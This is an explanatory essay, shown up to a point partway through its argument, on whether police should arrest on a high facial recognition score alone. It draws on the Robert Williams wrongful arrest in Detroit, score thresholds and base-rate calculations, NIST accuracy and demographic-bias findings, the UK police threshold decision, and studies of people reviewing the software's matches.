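# Should a High Automated Score Replace Police Investigation Before an Arrest?

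## How a computer match leads to an arrest

Facial recognition software measures how alike two photographs of faces are. Police mostly use it to identify strangers. For example, if a shop camera films a theft and nobody recognises the thief, a computer can search millions of stored photographs for a similar face. Before an arrest, an officer picks the image to search with, an examiner picks a face from the results, and a detective investigates and applies for a warrant. In Detroit, a prosecutor and then a magistrate must approve the warrant. The dispute is over how much these people must add to the computer's result before police may arrest someone.

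*Finding a Broadly Practical Approach for Regulating the Use of Facial Recognition* (Peterson, Jackson and colleagues, 2023), a study for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes searches for an unknown person from two other police uses of the software. In a one-to-one check, the software compares a person with a single stored photograph, as when jail staff confirm a prisoner's identity. In live surveillance, it compares the faces passing a camera with those on a list, such as people with open warrants, and alerts officers on the spot. If there is a warrant, it already supplies the grounds for an arrest and the match only has to establish who the person is, though officers may have to decide within moments. In a search for an unknown suspect, the crime is over and police have time, but the match matters far more because nobody had any reason to suspect the person until the computer returned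 that face.

Number-plate readers, gunshot detectors and weapon detectors also prompt police action. One woman who sued over her arrest alleges that a face match led Detroit police to her, but the police told Michigan Public (2025) that a plate seen at a crime scene did. DNA and fingerprint databases also return automatic hits. *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop* (Adensamer and Klausner, 2021) points out that a search of a larger database is more likely to produce a suspect even when the culprit is not in it.

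### From an image to a list of candidates

The best-documented case of a face search leading to a wrongful arrest is that of Robert Williams, a Black man from a suburb of Detroit. It was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest from a false face match, according to *Williams v. City of Detroit*, a case summary by the American Civil Liberties Union, whose lawyers represented him. Williams sued the city, and the lawsuit produced sworn testimony about nearly every step from the search to the arrest.

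On 2 October 2018 a man in a baseball cap took five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit while security cameras filmed him. Five months later Detroit police sent three stills from the video to the Michigan State Police and asked for a search. An examiner there, Jennifer Coulson, chose one still and cropped other people out of it. The cropped image became the probe image, the picture of the unknown person submitted for a search.

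The image was of poor quality. In *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King*, King (2023), a biometrics researcher whom Williams's lawyers hired, put the face at roughly 43 by 44 pixels, with 17 to 20 pixels between the eyes. Vendors had told him that the chance of a false match rises significantly when there are fewer than about 35 pixels between the eyes. The cap hid the forehead and hairline, and shadow covered much of the rest of the face. King argues that an automatic quality filter should keep such images out of a search.

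The software turns the face in the probe image into a numerical description and compares it with the descriptions of all the faces in the gallery, the database of known people. Michigan's gallery held about 49 million images, including current and expired driving licences, arrest photographs and some prison photographs. Each comparison yields a similarity score, a number for how alike the two images are by that software's measure. People in the field also call it a "confidence score" or "likelihood score", but it is not the probability that the images show the same person. Each manufacturer computes the score in its own way, so the same number can mean different things in different products.

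An agency can set a threshold, the lowest score that the system reports as a match. In King's example, the threshold is 0.980, so the operator sees only faces that score 0.980 or higher. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate, the share of comparisons between two different people that reach the threshold, but it also makes the system miss more true matches. An agency can also skip the threshold and have the system return a fixed number of faces, however low they score. Either way, the operator receives a candidate list, which is the set of gallery faces that the system returns, usually ranked by score.

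Michigan had apparently set its system to return a fixed number of images. The system ran two algorithms over the same gallery, and each returned 243 images. The operator therefore gets a full list even if the culprit's photograph is not in the gallery, and if it is, up to 242 of the faces still belong to other people. In the Shinola search, the algorithm from the company Rank One Computing ranked an expired licence photograph of Williams ninth. None of the images returned by the other algorithm, from NEC, showed him. A parallel search of the FBI's database, which returns either 50 faces or none, returned none. Williams's current licence photograph was also in the Michigan gallery, but it appeared on neither list. King regards that absence as an obvious sign that the match was doubtful. This seems right, because if the man in the video were Williams, one would expect his newer picture to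 resemble the thief as well.

### A person chooses the face

The Michigan State Police's *FR Frequently Asked Questions* says that once the computer has produced the list, the "examiner, not the computer, decides" whether any face on it is similar enough to pursue. Engineers and lawyers call this a human in the loop, meaning that a person must review or approve a system's output before anyone acts on it. How good a safeguard this is depends on what the person does. In a 2019 affidavit published by the American association of criminal defence lawyers (NACDL, 2019), an expert on police searches wrote that a search involves several human decisions, each of which can introduce bias.

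Coulson described her method in the ACLU's *Videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2023), a transcript from the lawsuit. She goes down the list and compares each face with the probe image, checking the corners of the eyes, the tip and wings of the nose, the line of the lips, the ears and the growth of facial hair. She looks at roughly the first 25 faces if the probe image is clear, and up to 150 if it is poor. The scores appear directly below the photographs, but she does not use them. She knows, however, that the list runs from most to least similar. In the Shinola search, she thought Williams's face was similar enough to put him forward, although she knew that the second algorithm had not returned him. No procedure required her to act on that fact or to look up his other photographs.

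She recorded the quality of the probe image as "poor". By King's count, she could compare only five of the thirteen features on her worksheet (the eyes, nose, mouth, cheeks and facial hair) without noting some obstruction. A senior colleague reviewed the match and approved it four minutes after receiving it. Peterson and colleagues describe the ideal as a trained examiner followed by blind peer review, in which the second person does not know what the first concluded. This reviewer received a report that already presented Williams as the lead, but not the candidate list or the worksheet.

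Detroit police received the report with the two photographs, but not the score, the other candidates or the worksheet, which could have shown how uncertain the match was. The examiner ignored the score and the detective never saw it, although people often cite the case as the classic example of police trusting a computer's score. King suspects that the score was low enough to be typical of false matches, though he had no access to the figure.

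### From a lead to a warrant

At this point police have an investigative lead, which gives them a person to look into but does not itself justify an arrest. In the United States an arrest requires probable cause, the level of justification the Constitution demands. Courts have worked out its exact meaning case by case. The detective then looks for anything else that ties the person to the crime. The most useful find is independent corroboration, which is evidence pointing to the same person that the match neither produced nor shaped. A fingerprint on the display case would qualify, as would a phone record that places the suspect in the shop.

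The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which sets out Williams's claims, describes what the Detroit detective did instead. It is one side's account, and the parties settled the lawsuit, but its main points agree with King's reading of the police records. A salesperson had spoken with the thief face to face for about 25 seconds. The detective tried to arrange for shop staff to look at photographs, but the company did not want to force its employees into court. So he turned to a security contractor who had not been in the shop that day and had seen the thief only in the video the police had. Another officer had told her that facial recognition had produced a match. Holding a still from the video, she compared it with six photographs and picked Williams.

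King objects to this step because police rules barred detectives from treating a trained examiner's opinion of a poor picture as an identification, yet here they accepted an untrained person's opinion of the same footage.

According to Williams, nobody asked where he had been at the time of the theft (driving home from work, outside Detroit), and nobody took fingerprints or DNA from the shop. The detective believed the thief had also robbed other shops, and police had a number plate from those thefts that had no connection with Williams. The detective left this exculpatory evidence (evidence that tends to clear a suspect) out of his warrant request. He also omitted that his witness had not seen the theft and that the matching photograph came from an expired licence. He wrote of the search that "Facial Recognition came back with a hit", according to the police report quoted in PBS's *Detroit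 police challenged over face recognition flaws*.

A sergeant who worked mainly in administration signed the request because none of the detective's own supervisors was in the office. Neither the prosecutor who authorised it nor the magistrate who issued the warrant in August 2019 had received the video. On 9 January 2020 officers arrested Williams in his driveway in front of his wife and two small daughters, and he spent about thirty hours in custody. When investigators showed him the still, he held it up beside his face, and they could see that he was not the man. White (2024) reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* that prosecutors dropped the charge two weeks after the arrest, and that in 2024 the city agreed to pay Williams $300,000 and change how its police use the technology.

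On paper, the police skipped surprisingly few steps. An examiner, a reviewer and a witness all accepted the match, but they were looking at the same blurred footage. The sergeant, prosecutor and magistrate who approved the arrest relied on what the detective wrote about that footage. The police did not check the quality of the probe image, look at Williams's other photograph, investigate his whereabouts, get an identification from someone who had met the thief, or give an honest account of the gaps. James Craig, Detroit's police chief at the time, blamed the detective for "clearly sloppy, sloppy investigative work". King also blames the department, which gave its investigators a search tool without teaching them what the results meant.

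### The "investigative lead" rule

The Michigan State Police had printed a warning in capitals at the top of the report that went to Detroit, saying that the match was "an investigative lead only" and "not probable cause to arrest". Such warnings date back to at least December 2017, when the US Justice Department published a guide for agencies drafting their own face recognition policies. In the passage King quotes, the guide describes search results as "advisory in nature" and requires further investigation before anyone connects a person with a crime. Peterson and colleagues note that the International Association of Chiefs of Police belonged to the group behind the guide, but by 2022 the association had still not written its own model policy because its members disagreed about the technology.

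Police leaders largely agree, at least in public, that a face recognition match should not be the only basis for an arrest. The chiefs' association calls a search result "a strong clue, and nothing more", a line that Wessler (2024) quotes in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* to attack the policy built on it. The association's Police Chief Magazine tells officers not to use the images as "the lone basis for any law enforcement action". Detroit's police department adopted nearly the same language in September 2019, before it arrested Williams. After the case became public, the department told NPR, in a report carried by WGCU (2020), that the software serves "to generate leads only".

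Wessler, a lawyer for the ACLU who worked on the Williams case, counts at least seven wrongful arrests in the United States up to April 2024 and concludes that such warnings do not work. In one case, Louisiana police relied on the search result alone to get a warrant for a Georgia man who had never been to Louisiana. The count shows that officers can read the warning and go ahead anyway. It does not show how often they do, because nobody has published the number of correct arrests that followed a match, and other wrongful arrests may never have come to light.

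The rule is also weak because it asks for "further investigation" without specifying what kind. The Detroit detective could say that his photo lineup counted, although it only added a second opinion about the same picture. Detroit's 2024 settlement with Williams is stricter because it requires independent and reliable evidence linking a suspect to the crime.

### When may police arrest?

There are three positions on what police need before they arrest someone a computer has matched. The first is that a high enough score is sufficient. The second is that a trained examiner must compare the two faces and agree with the computer. The third is that police need independent corroboration, however high the score and however sure the examiner. In a 2022 survey that Peterson and colleagues cite, a large majority of Americans rejected the first position, agreeing that a match alone should not be grounds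 for an arrest.

Even a rule of arresting on the score might well have spared Williams, if the threshold was strict and King is right that his score was poor. The human check failed. Two people at the Michigan State Police examined the match and let it through, although they were approving a lead and might have been more careful if they had known that their approval would put a man in jail. The third rule, requiring corroboration, would have protected him, because there was none to find. But sometimes a picture of the culprit is the only evidence police have, and then this rule leaves a guilty person free even when the match is correct.

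## What a high score says about whether the match is right

Face recognition software describes a face as a vector, a list of typically a few hundred numbers, which engineers call a template. The similarity score is usually the cosine of the angle between two templates, according to Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, a study of how people use the software's results.

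Calculating the cosine means multiplying the two lists together number by number, adding up the products, and dividing the total by the length of each vector in turn. Suppose a template had only two numbers. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products are 12 and 12, which add up to 24. Each vector is 5 units long, so the score is 24/25, or 0.96, and the vectors point in nearly the same direction. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), the products are 12 and −12, so the score is 0.

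The Federation of American Scientists' 2026 report *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes how developers train a neural network on pairs of photographs. The training procedure adjusts the network to raise the score when a pair shows the same person and lower it when the pair shows two different people. Nobody decides what each number in a template stands for. A well-trained network gives high scores to most pairs of the same person and low scores to most pairs of strangers. But a bad photograph of the right person can still score below a good photograph of a lookalike, in which case no threshold classifies both pairs correctly.

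### Why a 93% match is not a 93% chance

Developers can rescale match scores as they like. The algorithm that Mueller and colleagues used gave raw scores from −0.1 to 1, and anything above 0.3 counted as a match. The researchers rescaled the scores to put the threshold at 0.5, which they thought their participants would find easier to understand. A raw score of 0.90 became 0.93 for the same photographs. The "93% match" behind the arrest of Robert Dillon in Florida is a score on some scale of this kind.

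The US standards institute, NIST, runs the best-known accuracy tests of face recognition software. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) mentions developers that use score ranges of 0 to 1, 0 to 100 or 300 to 10,000. A threshold therefore applies only to one developer's algorithm, and often only to one version of it. NIST also states that similarity scores are not probabilities of a match.

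The same score can mean very different things in two products, even when both use a scale from 0 to 1. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, has tested two such products for British police. For NEC's software at a threshold of 0.6, Computer Weekly reported one false match per 6,000 searches of a list of 10,000 faces, or one per 60 million comparisons. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives figures for Cognitec's software that work out at roughly one false match per half a million comparisons at a threshold of 0.7. The tests used different photographs, but the product with the higher threshold made about a hundred times as many false matches per comparison.

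Percentages make the confusion worse. The ACLU ran members of Congress through Amazon's Rekognition software, which matched 28 of them to other people's arrest photographs. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the default threshold of 80%, while the company recommended 99% for police work. All 28 false matches had therefore scored at least 80%.

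Some developers also adjust each score based on the rest of the database. In an example with invented numbers, NIST shows a raw score of 6.626 falling to 5.026 after such an adjustment, while the best score in the same search rises from 9.810 to 10. With such software, the same two photographs can get a different score after the police add other people to the database.

### From a score to a probability

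The chance that a match is right depends on facts that nobody can find in the two photographs. It matters how many faces the software searched, how often strangers reach the threshold, and whether the culprit was in the gallery at all. A simple formula puts these together:

Chance that a returned candidate is the culprit ≈ (P × H) / (P × H + N × F)

Here P is the chance that the culprit is in the gallery, and H is the hit rate, or how often the software returns the culprit when he is there. N is the number of faces in the gallery, and F is the false match rate. Over many searches, the software returns an average of P × H correct candidates and N × F wrong ones per search, so the formula gives the share of all candidates that are correct.

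Suppose a hypothetical police system has a gallery of a million faces, an even chance that the culprit is in it, a hit rate of 90% and a false match rate of one in a million. On average, a search would return 0.45 correct candidates (0.5 × 0.9) and 1 wrong one (1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000). The chance that a given candidate is the culprit would be 0.45/1.45, or about 31%.

A match from software that wrongly matches only one pair of strangers in a million is strong evidence, but the candidate here is still probably not the culprit. The match has a likelihood ratio of 900,000, meaning it is 900,000 times more probable if he is the culprit than if he is not (0.9 divided by one in a million). But before the search, any one person in the gallery had only a one in two million chance of being the culprit. Multiplying that chance by the likelihood ratio gives odds of 0.45 to 1 that the candidate is the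 culprit, or a probability of about 31%.

Suppose a stricter threshold cuts the hit rate to 60% and the false match rate to one in 100 million. The average search now returns 0.30 correct candidates and 0.01 wrong ones, so the chance that a candidate is the culprit rises to about 97%. But the search also misses four in ten of the culprits who are in the gallery, instead of one in ten.

The strict threshold does not guarantee 97% in every search, however:

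| Illustrative case | Chance culprit is in gallery (P) | Hit rate (H) | Gallery size (N) | False match rate (F) | Chance a candidate is the culprit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose threshold | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 31% |
| Strict threshold | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 97% |
| Strict, culprit probably not in gallery | 0.05 | 0.6 | 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 75% |
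| Strict, gallery as large as Michigan's | 0.5 | 0.6 | 49 million | 1 in 100 million | 38% |

The last row somewhat understates the figure for large databases, because a gallery of 49 million photographs is also more likely to include the culprit. But P cannot exceed 1, however many strangers a larger gallery adds. Even if the culprit were certain to be in the gallery, the figure would rise only to 55%.

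The formula treats all returned faces alike, but police may reasonably trust the top one more. If the culprit's photograph always outranked the strangers, the top face in the loose-threshold example would be the culprit about 56% of the time. A face that scores far above the threshold also deserves more trust than one that barely reaches it. To account for this, one can use the candidate's own score as the threshold, with the hit rate and false match rate at that score. A high score can therefore be excellent evidence, provided someone has measured how often strangers score that high.

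Measuring this is difficult because a tester needs several hundred million comparisons between different people to see even a handful of errors at a rate of one in 100 million. The vendor ROC, formerly Rank One Computing, argued at a NIST conference in April 2025 that tests of one-to-one comparison should move to false match rates of one in 10 million and one in 100 million, but conceded that this would take a lot of data.

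P is even harder to estimate, because police searching for a stranger do not know whether they have his picture. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) presents a method for estimating from the search results whether the person is in the gallery. The method was about equally accurate across demographic groups but worked only with newer face recognition software. A detective could also make a rough guess at P. A thief who has robbed several local shops has probably been arrested before, but the detective can't assume that about a tourist.

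Other evidence can make up for a weak match, even if that evidence is only moderately good. At the loose threshold, the odds that the candidate is the culprit are 0.45 to 1, or about a 31% chance. A phone record that is 20 times more probable if he is the culprit than if he is not would raise the odds to 0.45 × 20 to 1, which is 9 to 1, or a 90% chance.

This multiplication is valid only if the evidence is independent of the match. A witness who says that the candidate looks like the man in the video adds much less than a factor of 20, because the software chose the candidate for that resemblance and almost any false match would also look like him.

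### What NIST's tests found

NIST tests one-to-many searches, the kind police use for unknown suspects, on galleries of up to 12 million people. It reports a miss rate, the share of people in the gallery whom the software fails to return. It also measures the false positive identification rate, or false alarm rate, which is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that return somebody anyway. Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST 1:N* explains that, to compare developers fairly, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that the false alarm rate is 3 in 1,000 and then ranks the algorithms by miss rate.

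The test results are very good. Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark* reports that in the spring of 2025 NEC had the best score on a gallery of 12 million arrest photographs, with an error rate of 0.07%. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had taken first place in all the arrest-photograph categories, including the one with 12 million people, and had cut its errors on border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. The Federation of American Scientists says that results on one arrest-photograph test improved fivefold between 2020 and 2025.

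With such figures, the formula gives a high probability that the match is right. When false alarms are rare, the false alarm rate is close to N × F, so with NEC's result and an even chance that the culprit is in the gallery, the probability is 0.4997/(0.4997 + 0.003), or 99.4%. Even if the culprit had only a 5% chance of being in the gallery, it would be 94%. Anyone who argues that a score can never be enough for an arrest has to address these figures.

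However, they come from searches with good photographs and a strict threshold, and many police searches have neither. NIST calls a search "lights out" when it has a high threshold and people seldom check the results, as when passengers board an aircraft. It calls a search that returns a fixed number of faces, like Michigan's in the Williams case, "investigative." Without a threshold, every search for someone who is not in the gallery returns strangers, so the false alarm rate is 100%. Even if the culprit had been certain to appear on one of Michigan's lists of 243 faces, each face on it would have had, on average, about a 0.4% chance of being his.

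NIST considers fixed-length candidate lists appropriate for police work because people then investigate the candidates. It is therefore a mistake to defend an arrest that followed an investigative search with accuracy figures from lights-out tests, which measure a different use of the same software.

### Poor images, lookalikes and relatives

In June 2026, Grother, a NIST scientist, gave a talk on whether face recognition is a solved problem. *Session 1 — Benchmarking and Evaluation* (Liguori, 2026), a summary of that meeting, reports that one of his examples was a picture of John Lennon that software failed to match in 2014 but matched in 2025. He listed remaining problems, including very poor images, faces that have aged many years, children and injuries. He also described a "capture envelope", the range of conditions within which recognition works. The head may turn or nod by only about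 five degrees in his illustration, and a camera above a shop door rarely gets a picture that close to frontal.

Even a moderate loss of image quality greatly increases misses. The Federation of American Scientists compares the best system's results on arrest photographs with its results when it searches visa photographs for a match to a picture from a self-service kiosk. The miss rate was about eighteen times higher in the kiosk searches, at roughly one in 30, even though people at a kiosk stand close to the camera and usually cooperate.

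For video, *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) compared the best algorithms of 2015 with those of 2024 on the same footage. The miss rate fell from 24% to 3% in a sports arena and from 35% to 5% in an airport-style concourse. News footage of celebrities, who often appear in profile, remained difficult, though the miss rate fell from 62% to 20%. In a separate test with long lenses and cooperative subjects, recognition was possible at 300 metres but became much worse from 650 metres. However, the largest gallery in these tests held 48,000 people, about a thousandth of the number of images in Michigan's.

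These are all misses, which help the culprit but do not by themselves put an innocent person in jail. If the threshold stays high and the photograph is bad, the software will usually return nobody. An innocent person is at risk when the agency responds to bad photographs by lowering or removing the threshold, because the list of possible matches then fills with strangers.

The effect of poor photographs on false matches is less clear. According to NIST, poor photographs can make some kinds of false match more or less common, depending on the algorithm, and nobody has fully worked out the pattern. Police therefore cannot assume that a false match rate measured on passport-style photographs holds for a blurred still. The faces in the National Physical Laboratory's test had about 200 pixels between the eyes, while the face that led police to Williams had 17 to 20.

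Lookalikes are a problem even with perfect photographs. A false match rate is an average over many pairs of people, but a search returns the most similar face in the gallery, and a larger gallery tends to contain closer lookalikes. Identical twins are the extreme case, and the National Physical Laboratory had one pair among its volunteers. The software never mistook one twin for the other, but the score between them was in the range typical of two photographs of the same person. If only one twin had been in the gallery, a search for the other could easily have returned the wrong twin with a high score. The laboratory excluded comparisons between the twins from its error rates.

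Other close relatives presumably fall between twins and strangers. If a culprit has never been arrested but his brother has, and only the brother is in the gallery, the software may well rank the brother first. The brother may also live in the same town and know the same people, so some of the later evidence would fit him too. A higher threshold might not rule him out, but a fingerprint or a good alibi still could.

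### The same score for different people

Software makes false matches more often for some groups than for others. The Federation of American Scientists averaged NIST's results for the ten best one-to-one algorithms. The false match rate was about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times higher for women than for men, and 2.9 times higher for people over 65 than for those aged 20 to 35. The most accurate algorithm in March 2025 wrongly matched Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 about once in 15,000 comparisons, and West African women over 65 about once in 50.

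NIST found these differences in false matches even with good photographs, so better cameras would not remove them. It attributes them to developers training their algorithms on too narrow a range of faces and not training them to equalise false matches across groups. Misses differ much less between groups, and some of that difference comes from poor photography, such as underexposure of dark skin.

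The largest ratios call for caution. The Federation of American Scientists notes that small groups give unreliable estimates, that cameras vary between countries, and that a wrongly labelled visa photograph can look like a false match. ROC's chief scientist told the federation that the company sees differences of only about 1.5-fold between racial groups in practice. He has an interest in a low figure, but he also sees real searches that outside researchers do not. Ratios also vary by product. In NIST's one-to-many results, one algorithm had about 200 times as many false alarms for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, while for another no group had more than three times as many. Some of the 200-fold gap arose because NIST's gallery held more than three times as many East Asian women.

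NIST uses an invented example to show how error rates and the makeup of the gallery combine. The gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is one in 100,000 between women and one in 10 million between men, and the software never matches a woman to a man. If the person searched for is not in the gallery, the search returns a false match about 20% of the time for a woman and 0.8% of the time for a man. These searches produce false matches 25 times as often for women, although women make up a fifth of the gallery.

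With those figures, and P at 0.5 and H at 0.9 as before, the formula gives a 69% chance that a returned woman is the culprit and a 98% chance for a returned man, even though both reached the same threshold in the same database. A rule that allows arrest above a certain score would allow the woman's arrest on much weaker evidence. An agency could avoid this by following NIST's advice to set the threshold for the group with the highest false alarm rate. UK police tried something close to that in 2024.

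### The UK Police National Database

British police forces share the Police National Database, an intelligence system that holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody. Officers make around 25,000 face searches of it each month, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the interior ministry. The Home Office published the *Summary* with the results of an accuracy test that it had asked the National Physical Laboratory to run on the Cognitec software behind these searches.

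The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and police cadets. It searched for them in a gallery of about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers from each of six groups by sex and ethnicity. In 3,513 searches the volunteer's own photograph was in the gallery, and without a threshold the software ranked it first in all but three. In another 3,914 searches the volunteer was absent, so any face above the threshold was a false alarm. The threshold made an enormous difference:

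| Threshold | Hit rate | False alarm rate, everyone | False alarm rate, Black women | False alarm rate, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

On this test, a threshold of 0.90 looks like a good trade-off. It removed every false alarm, and so the demographic differences in false alarms, while the software still found nine in ten of the people who were in the gallery. But the hit rate became less equal, at 87% for Black people and 98% for Asian people. Having no false alarms in 3,914 searches also doesn't rule them out, especially in the real database, which is about a hundred times larger than the test gallery and gives strangers far more chances to match.

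Jones (2026), a Home Office minister, told Parliament in *Police* that the department received draft findings in March 2024. Police leaders learned of the bias that September. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, that the National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that produced a potential match then fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results "of limited benefit", and the council reversed its decision the following month.

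It is hard to tell how much the police had lost. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced correct hits by only about seven percentage points. If the same was true of real searches, most of the potential matches that disappeared in 2024 were false, and officers were better off without them. But security camera images are worse than the laboratory's, so correct matches score lower and a strict threshold removes more of them. Nobody has published how many of the lost matches were correct, so neither the police chiefs nor their critics could show whether good leads had been lost.

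Neither the Home Office nor the police chiefs would tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is now in use. The Home Office says the software finds more than 99% of people who are in the gallery at "the operational setting". According to the laboratory's figures, that rate is consistent with a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where false alarms were common for Black women and rare for white women. The Home Office says human checks make up for this. A trained operator and then an investigating officer must examine each potential match, and police must look for corroboration before acting on it. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, according to the police chiefs' documents, but nobody knows how many people police had questioned because of a false match.

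The data protection regulator learned of the bias only shortly before the test results came out in December 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls it "disappointing" that nobody had told the office earlier. The police were also running version 5.5 of the software when Cognitec was already selling 5.9, and the company told Biometric Update that later versions had much less bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The Home Office has since bought a replacement from Idemia, which it says can run at settings with no significant demographic differences. It also asked the police inspectorate to examine these searches, and in March 2026 Jones told Parliament that the inspectors would look for wrongful arrests.

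The police chiefs' decision is defensible for generating leads. A detective who will investigate anyway can work with several wrong names for each right one, at least if the wrong names don't come mostly from the same groups. An arrest on the score alone would need a threshold so high that strangers almost never match. When British police raised their threshold toward that level, they lost three quarters of their potential matches.

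## The case for arresting on a high score alone

A police force could accept the loss of leads, set its threshold so high that strangers almost never reach it, and let officers arrest anyone who scored above it. Few people defend such a rule in public, but the arguments for it are better than that suggests. The best one starts from the weakness of the usual safeguard, which is a person comparing two photographs.

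### Software compares strangers' faces better than people do

People easily recognise someone they know, even in a poor picture. With strangers, according to the research that Mueller and colleagues review, average accuracy is often only 70–80% in tests where guessing usually scores 50%. Passport officers in one of those studies did no better than untrained volunteers. Software now does at least as well as the people who are best at this task, according to *Super-recognizers sample visual information of superior computational value for facial recognition* (2025).

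Mueller and colleagues studied how people work with software that makes no mistakes. They assembled 160 pairs of photographs of men, with an ethnic mix like London's, and recruited Londoners online. In 144 pairs, both photographs showed the same man. Only 16 pairs, or 10%, showed two different men, because impostors are rare at a real passport desk. The software was right about all 160 pairs. The researchers told participants to expect about 10% mismatches and said the software had been over 99.9% accurate on earlier faces. Participants rated each pair from "definitely different" to "definitely same", then saw the software's result and rated the pair again. One group of 54 people saw the similarity score, and another group of 56 saw only the word "match" or "mismatch".

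Both groups improved by a similar, moderate amount. Anyone could have got a perfect result by copying the software, but nobody did, because people often overruled it. Distrust doesn't seem to explain this, since in the group asked about trust in AI, answers were unrelated to how much the software had helped. The software's correct results may often have looked wrong to the people using it. In a further experiment, 111 people who never saw the software's results rated how alike two faces looked, and their ratings correlated only moderately with the software's scores (0.54 for matching pairs).

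Seeing the score did make people change their ratings less when it was near the threshold. People who saw only the verdict were swayed as much on borderline pairs as on clear ones. They also drifted quickly towards answering "match", so they missed more of the mismatches. The researchers therefore recommend always showing users the score, which the Detroit detective in the Williams case never received.

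In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) found that people do worse than the software helping them, even when it makes occasional mistakes. Real software had classified all 168 pairs of faces in their test correctly, so they simulated software that made errors on the pairs that had scored closest to the real software's threshold. In their first experiment, the simulated software was right on 82 of 84 pairs, or 97.6%. Participants scored 75% alone and 83% with its help, so giving them the final decision raised the number of errors from two to about 14. In a second experiment, participants also saw a similarity score and reached 87%, or about 11 errors.

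Participants were not good at catching the software's mistakes either. When it wrongly matched two different people, accuracy on those pairs was 15 percentage points lower than for unaided judgements. In a later experiment, participants often missed the errors even when the researchers placed them on pairs that people normally find easy.

People do even worse when the software returns a list of candidates. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), participants looked for a person among eight faces selected by commercial software and made mistakes on more than half of the lists. Carragher and Hancock add that when the right person was absent, participants rejected the whole list only 45% of the time and otherwise chose a wrong face. Passport officers who checked about 60 such lists a day did no better than students.

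Specialists do better, but their judgement is not reliable enough to be conclusive. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (2023) reports scores on a candidate-list test of 69% for forensic examiners and 46% for students. Seven "super-recognisers", people who are exceptionally good at remembering faces and telling them apart, scored 76%.

Police have also long arrested people on the word of an eyewitness. Wells and colleagues (2020) pooled field studies of 6,734 lineups with real witnesses. About 24% of the witnesses, and more than a third of those who picked anyone, picked a filler, someone police had added to the lineup and knew to be innocent. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025) cites an estimate that mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to 68% of false incarcerations, although this figure does not measure how often witnesses are wrong. A defender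 of the score can reasonably argue that if a witness's choice can justify an arrest, so can a match with a 97% chance of being right.

A lineup has a protection that a database search lacks. When a witness picks a filler, someone the police already know is innocent, they know at once that it is a mistake. The database has no fillers, so every false match that reaches a detective makes someone a suspect.

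### A second look at the same photographs

These experiments show that people add little by comparing two photographs that good software has already compared. None of the experiments gave participants a fingerprint, a phone record or an alibi to consider, so they don't measure what an investigation adds.

An examiner's approval can be much weaker evidence than a phone record. In the earlier example with the loose threshold, the candidate had a 31% chance of being the culprit. Suppose, for illustration, that an examiner approves 85% of correct matches and 50% of false ones. Approval is then only 1.7 times as probable if the candidate is the culprit (0.85/0.5), so it raises the chance that the match is right from 31% to 43%, whereas the phone record raised it to 90%.

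The claim that human review makes results worse also needs qualifying. If an arrest requires both a high score and an examiner's agreement, the examiner can only veto matches. A bad examiner will reject some correct matches, but cannot cause the arrest of anyone the software had rejected. Examiners do add false matches when the software returns a fixed number of faces for them to choose from, as in Michigan. The experiments therefore support using a strict threshold before anyone looks at the faces more strongly than they support removing the examiner afterwards.

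Some people are also much better than others at judging when to overrule software. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024) tested 160 people with simulated software that was right 95% of the time. On average they did worse than the software alone, but a few scored 100% with its help, so they must have overruled it every time it was wrong.

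Mueller and colleagues' test included only 16 pairs of different men, so its perfect result does not show that software can be trusted with an arrest. Even with no errors on those pairs, the actual false match rate for similar pairs could plausibly be as high as 17%. A search of a large gallery needs a rate of around one in 100 million, which takes far bigger tests to establish.

### A dangerous suspect may not wait

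While police investigate, a violent suspect may flee or attack someone else. Suppose that checking a match takes a day, and that a culprit left free for that day has a 5% chance of attacking someone. If matches are right 97% of the time, making 100 arrests a day earlier prevents about five attacks and jails three innocent people. Many people would accept that trade for a series of murders. But if matches are right only 31% of the time, the same 100 arrests prevent one or two attacks and jail 69 innocent people.

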